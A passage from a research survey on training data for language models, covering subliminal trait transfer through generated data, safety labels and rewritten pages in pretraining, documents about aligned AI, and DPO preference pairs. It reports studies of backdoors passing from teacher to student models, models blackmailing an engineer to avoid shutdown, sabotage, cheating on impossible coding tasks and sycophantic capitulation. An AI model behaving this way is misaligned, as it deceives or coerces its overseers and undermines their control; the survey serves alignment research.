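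A developer's filters may raise or lower these shares. Removing spam probably lowers them, but quality classifiers favour Wikipedia's style and so may favour pages that a model has rewritten. Rephrasing an AI-written page adds another generation of model output. To limit AI text, developers can rely more on older crawls, which contain little of it but also no recent information, or use detectors and watermarks (hidden statistical marks in generated text). *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) proves that such measures protect a generator from its own past outputs in some theoretical settings but fail in others.

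### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can acquire a trait from generated text that seems to have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. The researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to act as if it loves cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
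3. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often says "cat" far more than it did before. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but not between models with independent starting parameters. Harmful traits can also pass this way. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off, passed from teacher to student.

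A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting model matters. Let δ be the difference between the teacher's parameters and the starting model's, and let J be a matrix that gives the change in each output for a small change in each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by about Jδ. If the student starts from the same parameters, one small training step towards the teacher's outputs changes them by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and δ is

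δᵀ(ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖²

This can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or not at all, whatever the training text is about. A student with different starting parameters has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains this in more detail. The instruction to love cats works much like adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activity, and the student learns a similar vector because it helps predict the teacher's numbers. Traits that such a vector couldn't induce directly, like a preference for raccoons, didn't transfer either. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that the signal is concentrated, with five tokens per sequence carrying about 70% of the measured difference between biased and neutral models.

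### Replications and limits

Nief and colleagues found subliminal learning fragile. They used LoRA, a method that freezes a model's original parameters and trains a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called rank. The student's preference for wolves rose from 8.9% of answers to 50.4% at rank 32 but only to 10.3% at rank 512, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. The 50.4% fell to 12.9% when they removed the default instructions that the student had seen in training.

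Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer when training all the parameters of a small model, so LoRA isn't necessary. They also found it between models with different starting parameters, though it was usually much weaker. They compared students trained on a biased teacher's numbers with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers:

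| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so these figures may not reflect ordinary practice.

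A shared starting model mattered less when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, a common way to train small models. With this method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Ordinary prose may also pass on more from the teacher than numbers do. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence of transfer between models when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects, a setting that resembles rephrasing web pages more than generating lists of numbers does.

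### Why content filters miss it and what can help

A content filter checks one text at a time, so it can miss a teacher model's preference that shows up only as small differences across thousands of texts. Suppose the preference raises the share of the teacher's lists that start with a 7 from 10% to 11%. No single list looks suspicious, but over 10,000 lists the difference is more than three times what chance would typically produce, and training can pick it up.

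Tang and colleagues tested this by replacing the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same overall frequencies. In small Pythia models, 40 to 92% of the transfer remained. In OLMo models only 5 to 36% remained, and similar tests on larger chat models had removed most of it. The order of the numbers must therefore often matter too.

The simplest precaution is to use a generator that doesn't share a starting model with the student. This weakens transfer but doesn't rule it out. The generator need not be expensive, since small ones usually rephrase well enough. The choice of generator may still affect quality. Tramel cites results in which four model families performed within a point of each other, but Niklaus and colleagues found larger gaps in their tests.

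Developers can also record which model and prompt produced each document, so they can find and remove a generator's text if they later discover a problem in that generator. Testing the generator beforehand helps, but Tang and colleagues found that teacher models with similar measured preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on how the teachers' own training documents expressed those preferences. Developers therefore need to know how the generator was trained as well as how it behaves.

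Some tools look for traits after they have been passed on. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identifies them from changes in a student's parameters, without access to the teacher's data. It also cites a method that recovers traits from the data by searching for a prompt that would explain that data. These tools are new, and a developer might not recognise an unfamiliar trait.

The risk is probably lower when a developer pretrains a new model from scratch on pages rephrased by a model from another family. Tang and colleagues found that models from early in pretraining acquired little from their teachers. The risk is higher when a developer fine-tunes a model on text from a close relative, such as an earlier assistant built on the same base model. Screening that text for bad content would not remove the risk.

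## Adding text about good AI behaviour to pretraining

Training text can shape how a model behaves as well as what it knows. A web corpus contains many descriptions of AI systems, from plots of films about murderous computers to research papers on models that deceive their developers. A model trained on this corpus and then told that it is an AI assistant may act like the AI systems described in that text. Developers can respond by removing the bad examples, adding good ones, or keeping both and labelling them.

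### Labelling good and bad text

Teaching preferences during pretraining began with Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They trained some models to avoid offensive text, some to avoid personal information such as email addresses, and some to write Python code that follows the standard style guide. Each model had 124 million parameters and was trained on 3.3 billion tokens. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of code in the training data.

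The best method overall was conditional training, which puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each segment, depending on whether its score passes a threshold. The model learns to predict the markers and the text together, by maximising

log p(c_1, x_1, c_2, x_2, ..., c_n, x_n)

where x_i is a segment and c_i is its marker. When the model is in use, the developer supplies the "good" marker first, and the model continues with the kind of text that followed this marker in training. It can still learn language and facts from the bad segments.

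Conditional training cut the average toxicity score of the model's unprompted writing from 0.0141 to 0.0011, with little or no loss on language tests. Removing the worst documents came first or second at preventing unwanted text for each goal, but for personal information and code it reduced general ability more than any other method.

Conditional training worked better when it started early. For personal information, the score (lower is better) was 0.0013 when conditional training lasted throughout, 0.0018 when it covered only the second half of training, and 0.0023 when it covered only the last tenth. Starting early also made the models harder to attack, although adversarial prompts were still getting steadily worse text out of every model after ten rounds.

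### Rewriting harmful pages

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal et al., 2025) combined filtering, rewriting and labels to train a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Two classifiers scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5, and the researchers used the higher score to miss fewer harmful pages. A Llama model then rewrote harmful pages to explain what was wrong or dangerous. For example, it turned the caption of a postcard showing a 1920 lynching into a conversation about racism between a parent and child. For the worst pages, the researchers generated dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, then turned these dialogues into "moral education" articles.

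After pretraining, every model had similar safety training and refused almost all harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school maths problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can wear away safety training. These are the shares of harmful requests that succeeded afterwards:

| Pretraining data | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
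| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The above and refusals | 25.1% |
| The above and moral education | 20.0% |
| Full method, with warning tags | 8.4% |

The warning tags appear at random positions in unsafe training text. As the model generates text, a search procedure can discard the half of the model's candidate continuations most likely to lead to a tag. When the researchers introduced tags only during fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded.

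Training on only the safest pages made the model slightly less robust than using no filter. Maini and colleagues think this happened because the training data contained no unsafe text, so the model hadn't learned how to respond to it.

### Safety reflections in ordinary text

Li and colleagues, who built the artificial world of drugs in *Beyond Safe Data*, used labels differently. Their method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, splits every document into segments of up to about 100 words and inserts a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" after each. Unsafe verdicts include a category, such as violence, and are followed by the end-of-document marker, so the model learns to stop there. The fine-tuning examples follow the same format.

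Each reflection is an assessment of the text just before it, and safe text has reflections too, so the model is constantly trained to check what it has just written. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way on 100 billion tokens recognised 91.2% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4% for a model trained on reflections only in post-training, though precision fell from 97.8% to 94.9%.

In the artificial world, the model trained with reflections named harmful drugs in 7.6% of attempts when the researchers supplied the opening of its answer, and in 2.2% after harmless fine-tuning. Its accuracy on safe questions did not fall. Rewriting the harmful statements as warnings worked far worse, with rates of 43.0% and 62.0%, both higher than with simple filtering.

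The protection depends on the developer keeping control of the model. When an attacker fine-tuned the 1.7-billion-parameter model on harmful examples, 79.5% of harmful requests succeeded. The rate was only 7% when the developer mixed a few safety examples into the attacker's data and made every response start with a reflection. The method could therefore help a company that offers fine-tuning as a service, but it would do little for an open-weight model.

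A classifier with 600 million parameters produced the verdicts. By the formula for filtering compute, running it on the whole corpus takes about 12% as much compute as training a 1.7-billion-parameter model, but only 0.2% as much as training one with 100 billion parameters.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether training on text about AI affects how a model behaves. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of DCLM web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining text, changing only the text about AI.

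To measure behaviour, they had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on writing about AI safety. Each describes a situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own.

Articles and similar sources supplied 2,671 of the questions. For each of these, other models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI chooses the aligned action and about as many in which it chooses the misaligned one, for a total of about 7.5 million of each kind. The documents included news stories, research papers and film plots. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so results on them could show whether any effect generalised.

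One model trained on the aligned documents and another on the misaligned ones, which made up about 1% of the training text in each case. A third trained on text from which a filter had removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the documents. These are the rates at which the models chose the misaligned action before post-training:

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
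| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped much more, and doing both worked about as well as only adding examples. But the added documents discussed the same dilemmas as the article questions. The textbook questions are a better test, though Claude wrote them too, in the same two-option format. A model could learn to pick the option that sounds responsible without being safer when it has real tools and a long task.

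The effect persisted after post-training with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model with misaligned documents was also better aligned than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier to correct later. But when they added misaligned documents only late in training, some of the harm lasted.

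Documents about good AI behaviour also worked when added late. A model trained on 500 million tokens of them at the very end of base training had a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on about ten times as many tokens throughout base training.

Adding the documents throughout training lowered the average score on seven capability tests from 49% to 45%, while adding them late lowered it to 47%. The biggest losses were 11 points each, on ARC-Easy and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. The researchers could do only one run per model, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

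### Tests by OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same documents on a larger model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy on 230,000 aligned documents (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of misaligned documents, and a third on neither. They then gave all three reasoning training but no safety training.

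On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the copies ranked as expected, though the gaps were smaller. On more realistic chat tests, copies trained on either kind of document generally did as well as or better than those trained on neither, and the aligned documents rarely led to better results than the misaligned ones. On tests where the model acts as an agent, such as impossible coding tasks that tempt it to cheat, average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests the documents may mainly make the model more aware of alignment as a subject, whichever choice the AI in the story makes. It also warns they may teach models to recognise tests.

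Anthropic had better results with different documents. Its constitution for Claude describes the character and values that the company wants its models to have. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained base models on generated documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that live up to it, then briefly fine-tuned them on ordinary conversations. In a test where a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the documents and stories together cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

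One collection of about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, described characters who set boundaries and stay calm in difficult conversations. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Documents taught the constitution's content better than chats containing the same information. The improvements lasted through reinforcement learning on tasks designed to make the model harmless.

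Kutasov and colleagues also found some support for the idea that models imitate the AI systems described in their pretraining text. In a test involving sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. They think the different name made the model rely more on expectations of AI behaviour it had learned in pretraining.

The companies' results may differ because Anthropic's documents explained principles and reasons, while OpenAI's described choices in particular scenarios. Anthropic also followed the documents with harmlessness training, which OpenAI left out. Aligned documents did still beat misaligned ones in OpenAI's blackmail test, which agrees with Anthropic's results. Anthropic has used its methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, but it also changed other parts of its safety training, so the behaviour of those models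 doesn't show how much the documents contributed.

### When later training points the other way

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined how easily later training can undo such lessons. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. The dispatcher can either follow a Charter of rules for sharing out work fairly or choose the cheapest crew. The researchers midtrained models on documents about dispatchers who follow the Charter, then trained them on 8,192 example decisions in which the Charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. Finally, they tested the models on cases where the two conflicted.

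GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, followed the Charter in 90% of these cases, compared with 37% for a control model that had not read the documents. But when 164 of the examples (2%) showed the dispatcher choosing the cheaper crew against the Charter, the rate fell to 13%. In conversation, this model still described and endorsed the Charter as readily as before, so a developer who only asked it about its values would have missed the change.

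The result is less surprising given that the other 98% of examples fit either motive, so only those 164 showed which one the developer wanted. Real post-training could easily contain similar examples by accident, such as coding tasks that a model can pass by cheating.

The documents were also less effective without worked examples. Documents with examples raised how often a 12-billion-parameter model followed the Charter from 22% to 65%, while documents that only described the rules raised it to 37%. Rules that the fine-tuning examples didn't demonstrate were hard to teach too. When GLM-4.5-Air was trained on examples of five rules, it followed the other two in 53% of cases, compared with 19% for the control model.

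Baines and colleagues cite mixed results from similar work. *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) found that documents about a model's specification can shape what the model learns from later fine-tuning. *Constitutional Midtraining* (2026) found benefits in several settings, but they were weaker when models had to resist active pressure.

### Whether bad text should go at all

The case for keeping some bad text is strongest for toxic language. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* found that models trained with toxic text are better at recognising it. Tice and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Li and colleagues (a different team from the one behind safety reflections), which found that toxic text helps a model represent toxicity internally, and so makes toxicity easier to correct in post-training. The poor result from training on only the safest pages also supports keeping some toxic text, although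 those pages lacked many other kinds of harmful content too.

Korbak and colleagues nevertheless found that filtering greatly reduced toxic output. This finding and the research in favour of keeping toxic text can both be true, because Korbak and colleagues measured what models wrote straight after pretraining, while the other research covers recognition or behaviour after further training. Filtering is useful for a base model that will have no safety training. A developer who plans careful post-training may do better to keep some toxic text, preferably with labels or explanations.

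These arguments don't justify keeping instructions for making weapons in the training data. A model that can recognise an insult can usually write one, but that does little harm because anyone can write an insult. Knowing how to make weapons is dangerous in itself, and labelling the instructions leaves that knowledge in the model, where an attacker could extract it. Removing a subject also doesn't necessarily stop a model from refusing questions about it, since Rathi and Radford's token filtering made their model more likely to refuse questions about medicine. Personal information is similar to weapons instructions, because a model can't reveal an address it was never given.

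The evidence for filtering out stories about misbehaving AI is mixed. Removing discussion of AI lowered misalignment in base models, but adding misaligned documents sometimes led to better behaviour after post-training. Adding documents that show good AI behaviour worked about as well with or without the filter, so a developer has little reason to discard 9% of a corpus to remove the ones that show bad behaviour. Tice and colleagues still see a case for removing some specific material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

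### How the effect scales

Baines and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on scale, because they varied both the size of the model and the amount of text about the Charter. These are the shares of test cases in which the models followed the Charter:

| Model | Text about the Charter | Control model | After Charter documents | With 2% conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 50 million tokens | 9% | 12% | 12% |
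| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 50 million | 22% | 65% | 9% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 50 million | 26% | 62% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 190 million | 43% | 75% | 5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, about 110 billion | 190 million | 37% | 90% | 13% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, about 110 billion | 1 billion | Not tested | 89% | 17% |

The smallest model learned almost nothing from the documents. Above that size, the amount of text needed did not clearly grow with the model, and five times as much text brought no further gain in the largest model. More text also gave little protection against conflicting examples. Most of these figures come from single training runs, and the two 27-billion-parameter control models differ by 17 points, so small differences are weak evidence.

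It is less clear how the number of documents should change as the corpus grows. Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion tokens of aligned documents, 1% of their training text. If the effect depends on the share of aligned documents, a run of 15 trillion tokens would need 150 billion. If it depends on their absolute number, as it seems to for harmful documents, 5.5 billion tokens might still be enough, but nobody has shown this for good behaviour in general.

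Adding the documents late may make the size of the corpus less important. The 500 million tokens that Tice and colleagues added at the end were only 0.09% of the training text. Anthropic significantly reduced misbehaviour with 14 million tokens of stories, and adding more documents improved its results.

Documents added late in training also take less compute to produce. At the speed reported for REWIRE's 70-billion-parameter generator, writing 5.5 billion tokens would take about 5,000 GPU-hours, a quarter of the 20,000 that Tice and colleagues needed for each training run. Writing 500 million tokens would take about 450 GPU-hours.

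Safety reflections have to cover much more text, because every segment gets one. The reflections reduced successful attacks at every model size Li and colleagues tested, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. But when models were trained on reflections only in post-training, their ability to recognise unsafe text improved quickly with model size, so larger models may need reflections only in the last part of pretraining.

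None of these experiments varied the size of the pretraining corpus while holding the number of added documents fixed. Tice and colleagues cite evidence that larger models trained on more data return more strongly to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. That could make documents about good behaviour more valuable in larger models, but it could also make the rest of the corpus harder to outweigh. Anthropic has no systematic evidence on how its methods scale, and it does not claim that they would stop a model from learning to cheat when its reinforcement learning tasks reward cheating.

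## Filtered and generated data in preference tuning

Preference tuning works directly on a model's answers, unlike training on documents about well-behaved AI, which shapes the model before it answers any users. In most open preference datasets, models write both responses in each pair and mark which is better, so the data is largely synthetic. Developers filter it as they do other training text.

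### How developers make the pairs

Olmo 3's Instruct models, which answer without long reasoning, trained on about 260,000 preference pairs. Ettinger and colleagues collected the prompts from real chats, maths problems, coding tasks, science questions, safety tests and other sources, and removed any that overlapped with their evaluation questions.

For part of the dataset, the developers then collected answers to each prompt from a pool of models and had GPT-4.1 score them. The highest-scoring answer became the "chosen" response and the lowest-scoring became the "rejected" one. For another part, they used no judge and treated a large model's answer as better than a small model's. They also added 10,000 longer conversations in which the chosen and rejected versions differ only in the last reply.

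The next step is to drop weak pairs. In the chat and multi-turn data, the developers kept only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens, so that the model wouldn't just learn to write longer responses. In a similar dataset for Olmo 3's reasoning models, they removed chosen responses that were off topic or mentioned other AI developers. They left the rejected responses unfiltered, because mistakes in them can make the contrast with the chosen responses more useful. The model then trains on the remaining pairs, usually for one epoch.

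### The loss of direct preference optimization

In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, the loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(β·log[π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)] − β·log[π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)])

Here x is the prompt, y_c is the chosen response and y_r is the rejected one. π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to a whole response y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference model gives to it. The reference model is a frozen copy from before preference tuning. A larger β keeps the model closer to that copy. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability.

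*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains where this loss comes from. Earlier methods maximise a reward r(x, y) while penalising the model for moving away from the reference model. The best possible model under that rule is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β·log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β·log Z(x)

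Under the standard model of preferences, y_c beats y_r with probability σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)). Both responses answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels in the subtraction, leaving the probability inside the DPO loss. Training maximizes the likelihood of the observed preferences.

These illustrative figures follow the pair about apple trees, with β set to 0.1:

| | Log-probability of "late winter" | Log-probability of "any time" | Margin | Loss |
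|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −20 | −15 | 0 | 0.69 |
| After training, good answer more likely | −18 | −21 | 0.8 | 0.37 |
| After training, both answers less likely | −22 | −25 | 0.8 | 0.37 |

The margin is the number inside σ. In the middle row, the good answer has gained 2 and the bad one has lost 6, so the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 6) = 0.8. The strength of each update is proportional to 1 − σ(margin), which falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.31 at 0.8, so pairs that the model already separates well have less influence.

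The last row shows a weakness of the method. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, so training can make the good answer less likely as long as the bad one falls further.

A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so long responses can dominate the loss. Many developers therefore use a length-normalised loss, which divides each term by the number of tokens in the response.

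### Written principles in place of human labels

People originally labeled which responses were better. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced their harmfulness labels with labels from a model that applies a short list of written principles, called a constitution. The model reads two responses and one of the principles, and picks the response that follows the principle better. These choices train a preference model, which supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. People still provided the helpfulness labels.

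The paper gives several reasons for the change. AI feedback might help people supervise systems that match or exceed human ability. Earlier harmless models had often been evasive, and the researchers wanted one that explained its objections. Written principles are also easier to inspect than many thousands of separate judgements, and a developer who changes them can relabel the data without hiring people again. (Anthropic's later use of constitution documents before post-training is a different method.)

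The labels also depend on how the judging model interprets the principles. Many later open recipes use a strong commercial model to score answers against a general guide. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, started with 271,000 prompts. Models with up to 72 billion parameters answered them, and GPT-4o scored the answers.

### Weak responses that teach a stronger model

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested whether such strong models were necessary. They kept Tülu 3's prompts and its 8-billion-parameter starting model, but had one small model write all the chosen responses and an even smaller one write all the rejected ones. No judge compared them. These are the average scores on 11 tests:

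| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Score of the 8-billion-parameter model after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion over 0.5 billion | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion over 1 billion | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion over 1.5 billion | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's original pairs | Several models, most much stronger | 63.0 |

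The best small pair matched the original data while using about 6% of the generation compute and avoiding roughly $10,000 of GPT-4o labelling. The 8-billion-parameter model also learned from responses by a model that scored 11 points lower, but fine-tuning it directly on responses from weaker models brought no gain.

A simpler experiment shows how this can happen. DPO trains a model toward the difference between the preferred and rejected responses, and the model can go far beyond either one. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters averaged 5.9 bold headings per response. Fine-tuning on responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4. When Geng and colleagues used DPO to make the model prefer three headings over two, the average rose to 81.1, with almost every word becoming a heading. Training it to prefer two over three lowered the average to 1.1, and training on pairs in which both responses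 had three headings left it nearly unchanged.

They also proved a version of the result for logistic regression. Let α_0, α_c and α_r measure how well the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher align with the true answer, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training helps if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α_0²) − α_0·noise > 0

where the noise term measures how far the teachers' errors reinforce the student's own. With many input features, these errors are nearly unrelated, so the noise is usually small. Suppose α_0 is 0.6, α_c is 0.3 and α_r is 0.1, which correspond to accuracies of about 70%, 60% and 53%. The useful signal is 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.128, even though both teachers are worse than the student. The signal shrinks as the student improves, and training for too long fits the teachers' errors.

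Olmo 3's developers used the same idea for their reasoning models. Further fine-tuning on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made their model worse. They then paired those responses with ones from Qwen3 0.6B, and preference tuning on 200,000 such pairs improved the model.

### Which pairs to keep

The quality gap between the two responses affects how much the student improves. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. The student's scores after training rose with the average rating gap up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. In the two datasets that made the student worse, the chosen responses came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. The chosen and rejected responses both became less likely during training, as in the last row of the apple-tree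 example. Geng and colleagues suspect that this does more harm when even the rejected response is better than anything the student could write.

Olmo 3's developers ran into a similar problem when they updated an older pipeline with a better judge and better response models. These are average scores on nine tests for a 7-billion-parameter development model:

| Preference data | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
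| Pairs from the earlier OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| Updated models and judge | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always in the pool | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst response as the rejected one | 57.4 |
| Large model over small model, no judge | 57.6 |
| Both kinds of pair together | 60.4 |

The better models brought no gain because good responses were too similar to one another. Making the rejected responses worse fixed this. Combining both kinds of pair scored 2.8 points higher on average than using unjudged pairs alone, but about 70% of that lead comes from one reasoning test, BigBenchHard.

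In the finished 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, preference tuning raised the score on a mathematics test from 74.4 to 86.6 and the score on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test graded by a model, from 42.2 to 69.7. The average safety score fell from 92.1 to 88.9.

Developers can also select preference pairs for difficulty and for agreement between judges. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, did both to build training data for reward models. They gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million.

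People first labelled a small "gold" set under strict rules. They could use search engines and language models, and had to search when checking facts, but made the final decision themselves. A reward model then trained on pairs that language models had labelled, and the researchers tested it on the gold set. For each gold pair, p is the probability that the reward model gives to the correct choice. The number of similar unlabelled pairs to fetch is

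k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and otherwise 8(1 − p), rounded up

The researchers therefore added eight similar pairs for each pair that the reward model got wrong, four for each pair with p = 0.6, and one for each pair with p = 0.95. Several language models each labelled the new pairs several times, with similar human-labelled examples in the prompt. The researchers combined the votes across models to reduce the effect of any one model's bias.

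After eight rounds and about a million pairs, the process continued without people. The trained reward model and a second one, trained only on human-verified data, checked the remaining pairs. Pairs were not relabeled if the reward model predicted their existing label with high confidence.

A reward model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on the resulting data averaged 75.2 on seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model in the comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. The 8-billion-parameter version built on Qwen3 reached 79.3. However, filtering by agreement keeps wrong labels when all the judges share a bias, and it is most likely to remove difficult pairs on which people reasonably differ.

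Developers can also have the student write the responses itself, which researchers call on-policy sampling. The pairs then contain mistakes the student makes, but the developer has to generate new pairs whenever the model changes. When Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own responses over those of a 3-billion-parameter model, its average score rose only from 63.9 to 64.3. The large gains from Qwen's pairs show that responses from other models can work well, although the starting models differ too much for a direct comparison.

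### What else the gap teaches

A large model differs from a small one in style as well as quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculated how well a single feature of style, such as bullet points, predicts which response is the chosen one:

accuracy = 1/2 + |p_c − p_r| / 2

where p_c and p_r are the shares of responses with that feature from the two models. If the large model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the small one in 30%, bullet points alone identify the chosen response 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this. With many models in the pool, the one that likes bullet points is sometimes on the losing side, so the shortcut works less well.

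In experiments on six models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, average scores rose for all six after tuning on judged preference pairs from many models. With unjudged pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, three models got worse and the others improved much less or not at all. For OLMo 2 1B, the judged data raised the average on four tests by 4.8 points, while datasets that each came from only two models lowered it by a mean of 0.1 points. Using more generators without a judge recovered part of the difference for most models.

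This conflicts with the result from Geng and colleagues, who used a single pair of Qwen models to match the performance of OLMo 2's judged data on a 7-billion-parameter model. The two teams used different students, generators and tests, and nobody has yet isolated which difference matters. Olmo 3's results suggest a mix is the safer choice.

Unwanted behaviour can pass to the student in the same way. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models abandon a correct answer when the user objects. The test used 1,000 factual questions that every model answered correctly at first, and 11 kinds of objection. For Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during preference tuning. The rate was 35% after training only on the 125,000 unjudged pairs, and 0.6% when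 the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs were swapped.

The increase comes from the difference between the two generators. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen responses, gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones, and DPO reinforces whatever the first generator does more often than the second. Across 15 students trained on different pairs of generators, the logarithm of the ratio between the two generators' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Six other methods that train on contrasting responses raised the rate at least as much as DPO. Ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses produced less than half of DPO's increase.

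Reading the data would not have revealed the cause. Only 11 examples in the dataset had a user correcting a fact, and none showed a model wrongly giving in. As with subliminal learning, the signal was spread thinly over many harmless-looking examples. Removing up to 60,000 examples flagged by an attribution method had little effect. Testing the generators beforehand would have given much better warning.

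### More pairs and too much optimisation

For DPO, more pairs help only up to a point. Olmo 3's developers found that scores on AlpacaEval and a logic test peaked at about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, after which more data had no effect or lowered them. Scores on a hard mathematics test were still rising in that range, so the developers treated dataset size as a setting to tune. The effect of prompt choice was also hard to predict, since adding more coding prompts lowered coding scores. Blank and colleagues report that sycophancy grows with the amount of data along a curve much like that of preference learning itself, so using fewer pairs to reduce sycophancy may also weaken preference learning.

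Reward models seem able to use far more preference data than DPO can. Skywork-Reward-V2, for example, was trained on 26 million pairs. The difference is probably that a reward model only learns to score responses, while each DPO update moves the language model further from where it started.

Moving too far is a problem even with a good reward model, because the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let a large reward model stand in for true human preferences, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised against the smaller ones. When they sampled many responses and kept the one with the best score, the true quality followed

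R(d) = d(a − bd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected responses have moved from the original model's, and a and b are fitted constants. If a is 1 and b is 0.1, true quality peaks at d = 5 and is back where it started at d = 10, while the small reward model's score keeps rising. For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve was d(a − b·log d). Larger reward models allowed more optimisation before quality fell.

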